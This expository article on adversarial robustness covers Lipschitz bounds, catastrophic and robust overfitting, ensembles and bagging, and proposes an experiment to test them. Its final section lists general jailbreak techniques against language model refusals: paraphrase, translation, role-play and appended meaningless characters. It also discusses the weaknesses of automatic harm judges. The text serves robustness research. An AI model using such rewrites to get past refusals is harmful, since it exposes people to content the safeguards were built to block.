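In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a law that relates the number of parameters to how smoothly a network can fit its data. Call a function L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. A small L limits what an attacker can achieve with a small change. Suppose a model with p parameters fits m noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, on inputs with n coordinates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, L must then be at least

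√(mn/p).

A smooth fit therefore needs about mn parameters, even though m parameters can be enough to fit the labels without smoothness.

The proof resembles the classical one for ERM. It starts with a single L-Lipschitz function, chosen before seeing the data, and Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1. In n dimensions, the function's output rarely differs from its average by more than about L/√n, so it varies too little to fit random noise in the labels. The probability that it fits the noise on m examples is at most about e^(−mn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. Unless p is at least about mn/L², there are probably too few for any to fit the noise.

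For CIFAR-10, mn is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The largest networks of Bartoldson and colleagues have more parameters than this. For their network with 79 million parameters, the formula gives L of at least 1.4, which is not a severe restriction. Photographs also vary in far fewer directions than Gaussian noise does, which would lower the required number of parameters.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this kind of law to the robust generalisation gap. They use squared loss, where σ² is the noise in the labels, and an attacker who can move an input by a distance ρ. If the average training loss without an attack is r, an attack changes each output by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√r + Lρ)². No predictor can have an expected loss below σ² on new data. The gap is therefore at least

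σ² − (√r + Lρ)².

For example, with σ² = 0.1, r = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06. The gap is related to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on the training inputs. A large gap is possible only if the class of robust losses has high Rademacher complexity, which in turn requires a large L.

The result explains why a smooth model that fits noise must have a gap, but not why the gap is larger under attack. The lower bound in the example is 0.09 with no attacker (ρ = 0) and shrinks as ρ grows. The law is also much weaker for arbitrary distributions, where it only requires L to be at least of order m^(1/n), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 before constants.

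More and colleagues also prove that, for the class of all L-Lipschitz functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the robust losses have at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ordinary ones. The highest and lowest outputs that an attacker can reach near x are themselves L-Lipschitz functions of x, so the attacker adds little variety to the losses. This result excludes cases in which classifiers err at isolated points. However, learning the whole class can require exponentially many examples in n, with or without an attacker.

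The experiments give limited support to the idea that networks are too small. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had lower robust test error, but at every width they tried, the error still rose from its lowest point by the end of training. Early stopping addresses this overfitting.

### The training procedure

Training against a weak attack can leave a network with no robustness. The quick method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one large step per image instead of several small ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained this way against changes of 12 levels labelled 80.23 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but none under AutoAttack. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust.

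*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a fast adversarial training method suffered catastrophic overfitting in half its runs. With a guard added, all four runs avoided it and averaged 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 0.46 percentage points above the strongest published fast method. Adversarial training with several steps and weight averaging still scored higher, but took several times as much computation.

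Rice and colleagues distinguish this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, the network is not robust even on the training images, as a stronger attack on them reveals. In robust overfitting, the network resists the attack on training images but fails against the same attack on new ones. Using a stronger attack during training would therefore prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessarily robust overfitting.

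The usual search also maximises the wrong quantity, a smooth loss rather than the classification error. This loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Suppose there are three labels, and one perturbation leaves the correct label with probability 0.40 and the others with 0.30 each. The network is still right, and its loss is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. The network is now wrong, but its loss is only 0.80, so the search selects the first perturbation, which is harmless. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) replaces this search with one that targets the classification error, and reports better robustness than standard methods at the end of training, when robust overfitting does the most damage.

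More and colleagues list several recent analyses that explain the generalisation gap through stability. A training algorithm is stable if swapping one training example barely changes its output, and a stable algorithm has a small gap. Adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training because a tiny change in the parameters can move the worst perturbation to a different part of U(x), where the gradient may be very different. Two runs that differ in one example can therefore drift further apart at each update. This is consistent with the benefit of stopping early, and it suggests averaging should help too. But a stability bound is only an upper limit on the gap, so a large bound does not prove that instability causes the gap seen in practice.

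### One network instead of a vote

Another possible explanation, from the theory, is that a single network is the wrong kind of output. Whether a vote among several adversarially trained networks would do better depends on whether they fail at different perturbations or the same ones.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a perturbation computed for one network often fools another trained on a different subset of the data, which gives some reason to expect networks to share weak points. Those networks were not adversarially trained, so the result does not show how often robust networks share their errors.

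Researchers have tried ensembles since the early years of the field. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) trained networks on bootstrap samples, among other ways of making them differ, and combined their predictions by voting. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), a majority vote over three adversarially trained networks reached a robust accuracy of 57.32 per cent against attacks on the vote itself, which is useful evidence that voting can work. However, these networks came from three different training methods, not from resampled data. The paper found that voting helps when the networks are diverse enough.

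*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) compared an ensemble of five networks with larger single networks. The ensemble reached 54.42 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 51.73 for a wider network and 52.32 for a deeper one. The first member of the ensemble alone scored 51.92, so the other four added 2.5 percentage points. These results do not establish a gain at equal computation, which would require training each single network with as much computation as all five members combined. Boosting also trains its members in sequence, so the result provides little evidence about ensembles of independently trained networks.

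*Strength in Numbers* (2018) gives evidence against applying the bagging theorem directly to neural networks. It found that an ensemble of smaller networks was more robust than one larger network, but attributed the gain to adversarially training the whole ensemble as a single model, not to training the members separately. Later work such as *Learning from Peers* (2025) also trains the members of an ensemble together, whereas bagging trains them independently.

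The closest experiment with resampled data is in network intrusion detection. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) applied bagging and boosting to adversarially trained collections of decision trees. Attacks succeeded 3 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for adversarially trained models without this step and 56 per cent for undefended models. The comparison overstates the benefit of the ensemble because it used the best type of model, which already scored 0.95 on the paper's robustness index, against an average of 0.80 for adversarially trained models. The study also used attacks that transfer from one model to another, which are weaker than attacks designed against the ensemble itself.

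Voting and network size may be related explanations. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that binomial bagging could be seen as overparameterisation, since many networks together have more parameters than one. Ensembles of simple random-feature models are known to be equivalent to single wider models, but nobody has proved this for adversarially trained networks.

### How to test bagging on networks

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri left open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalisation or reduce robust overfitting. No direct test of either 2026 algorithm on neural networks appears to have been published. A fair one would give the same total computation to three methods:

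- one larger network, trained on all the data
- a vote over five smaller networks, each trained on all the data from a different random start
- a vote over ten such networks, each trained on a random half of the data

If each small network makes the same number of passes over its data, ten runs on half the data take as much compute as five runs on all of it. The first two methods show the effect of voting, and the last two show whether resampling adds anything. Every choice, including when to stop, should use a validation set that none of the networks trains on, and the final comparison should use fresh test images.

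The experiment should include both networks trained to the end and networks stopped early. Long training brings each voter closer to the perfect fit that the proofs require. If the theory carries over, a vote over overfitted networks might recover much of the 8 percentage points that a single network lost in Rice and colleagues' work. The experiment should also report each voter's robust error on its own half of the data, to show how close the fit is.

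The attacks must target the vote. Small changes to the input usually leave the vote count unchanged, so it gives no gradient to follow. An attacker can instead lower the average margin by which the networks favour the correct label, concentrating on the networks whose answers are close to changing. Gradient-free attacks and perturbations transferred from single networks provide a further check. Each step of a gradient attack requires passes through all ten networks, so a test that limits the attacker to the computation used against one network would make the vote look more robust than it is.

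The experimenter should also record, for every test image, the largest share of voters that a single perturbation fools. The bagging proof controls this quantity, and anyone who already has a set of adversarially trained networks could measure it without training more. A vote will do little if the share is usually close to zero or well above half. It should help considerably if many images have a share of 20 or 30 per cent while most of the individual networks fail on them at different perturbations.

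### Language models

The same framework can describe a language model that should refuse harmful requests. The input x is a harmful request, the correct response is a refusal, and U(x) contains every prompt that makes the same request, including paraphrases, translations, role-play and versions with meaningless characters attached. Nobody can list this set or reliably check whether a prompt belongs to it, and rewriting a prompt may make it harmless, so that refusing it would be wrong. Developers are therefore in much the same position as a learner that has only an attack procedure, and success against known attacks doesn't guarantee success against new ones.

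Measuring the error is also harder for jailbreaks, because someone has to decide whether the model's answer is actually harmful, whereas for a photograph a program only has to compare the network's label with the correct one. Robey compared six automatic judges with the majority opinion of three experts on 100 prompts and responses, and measured both false alarms and missed cases. With an imperfect judge, the measured rate of successful attacks is no longer even a reliable lower bound, because some recorded successes may be false alarms.
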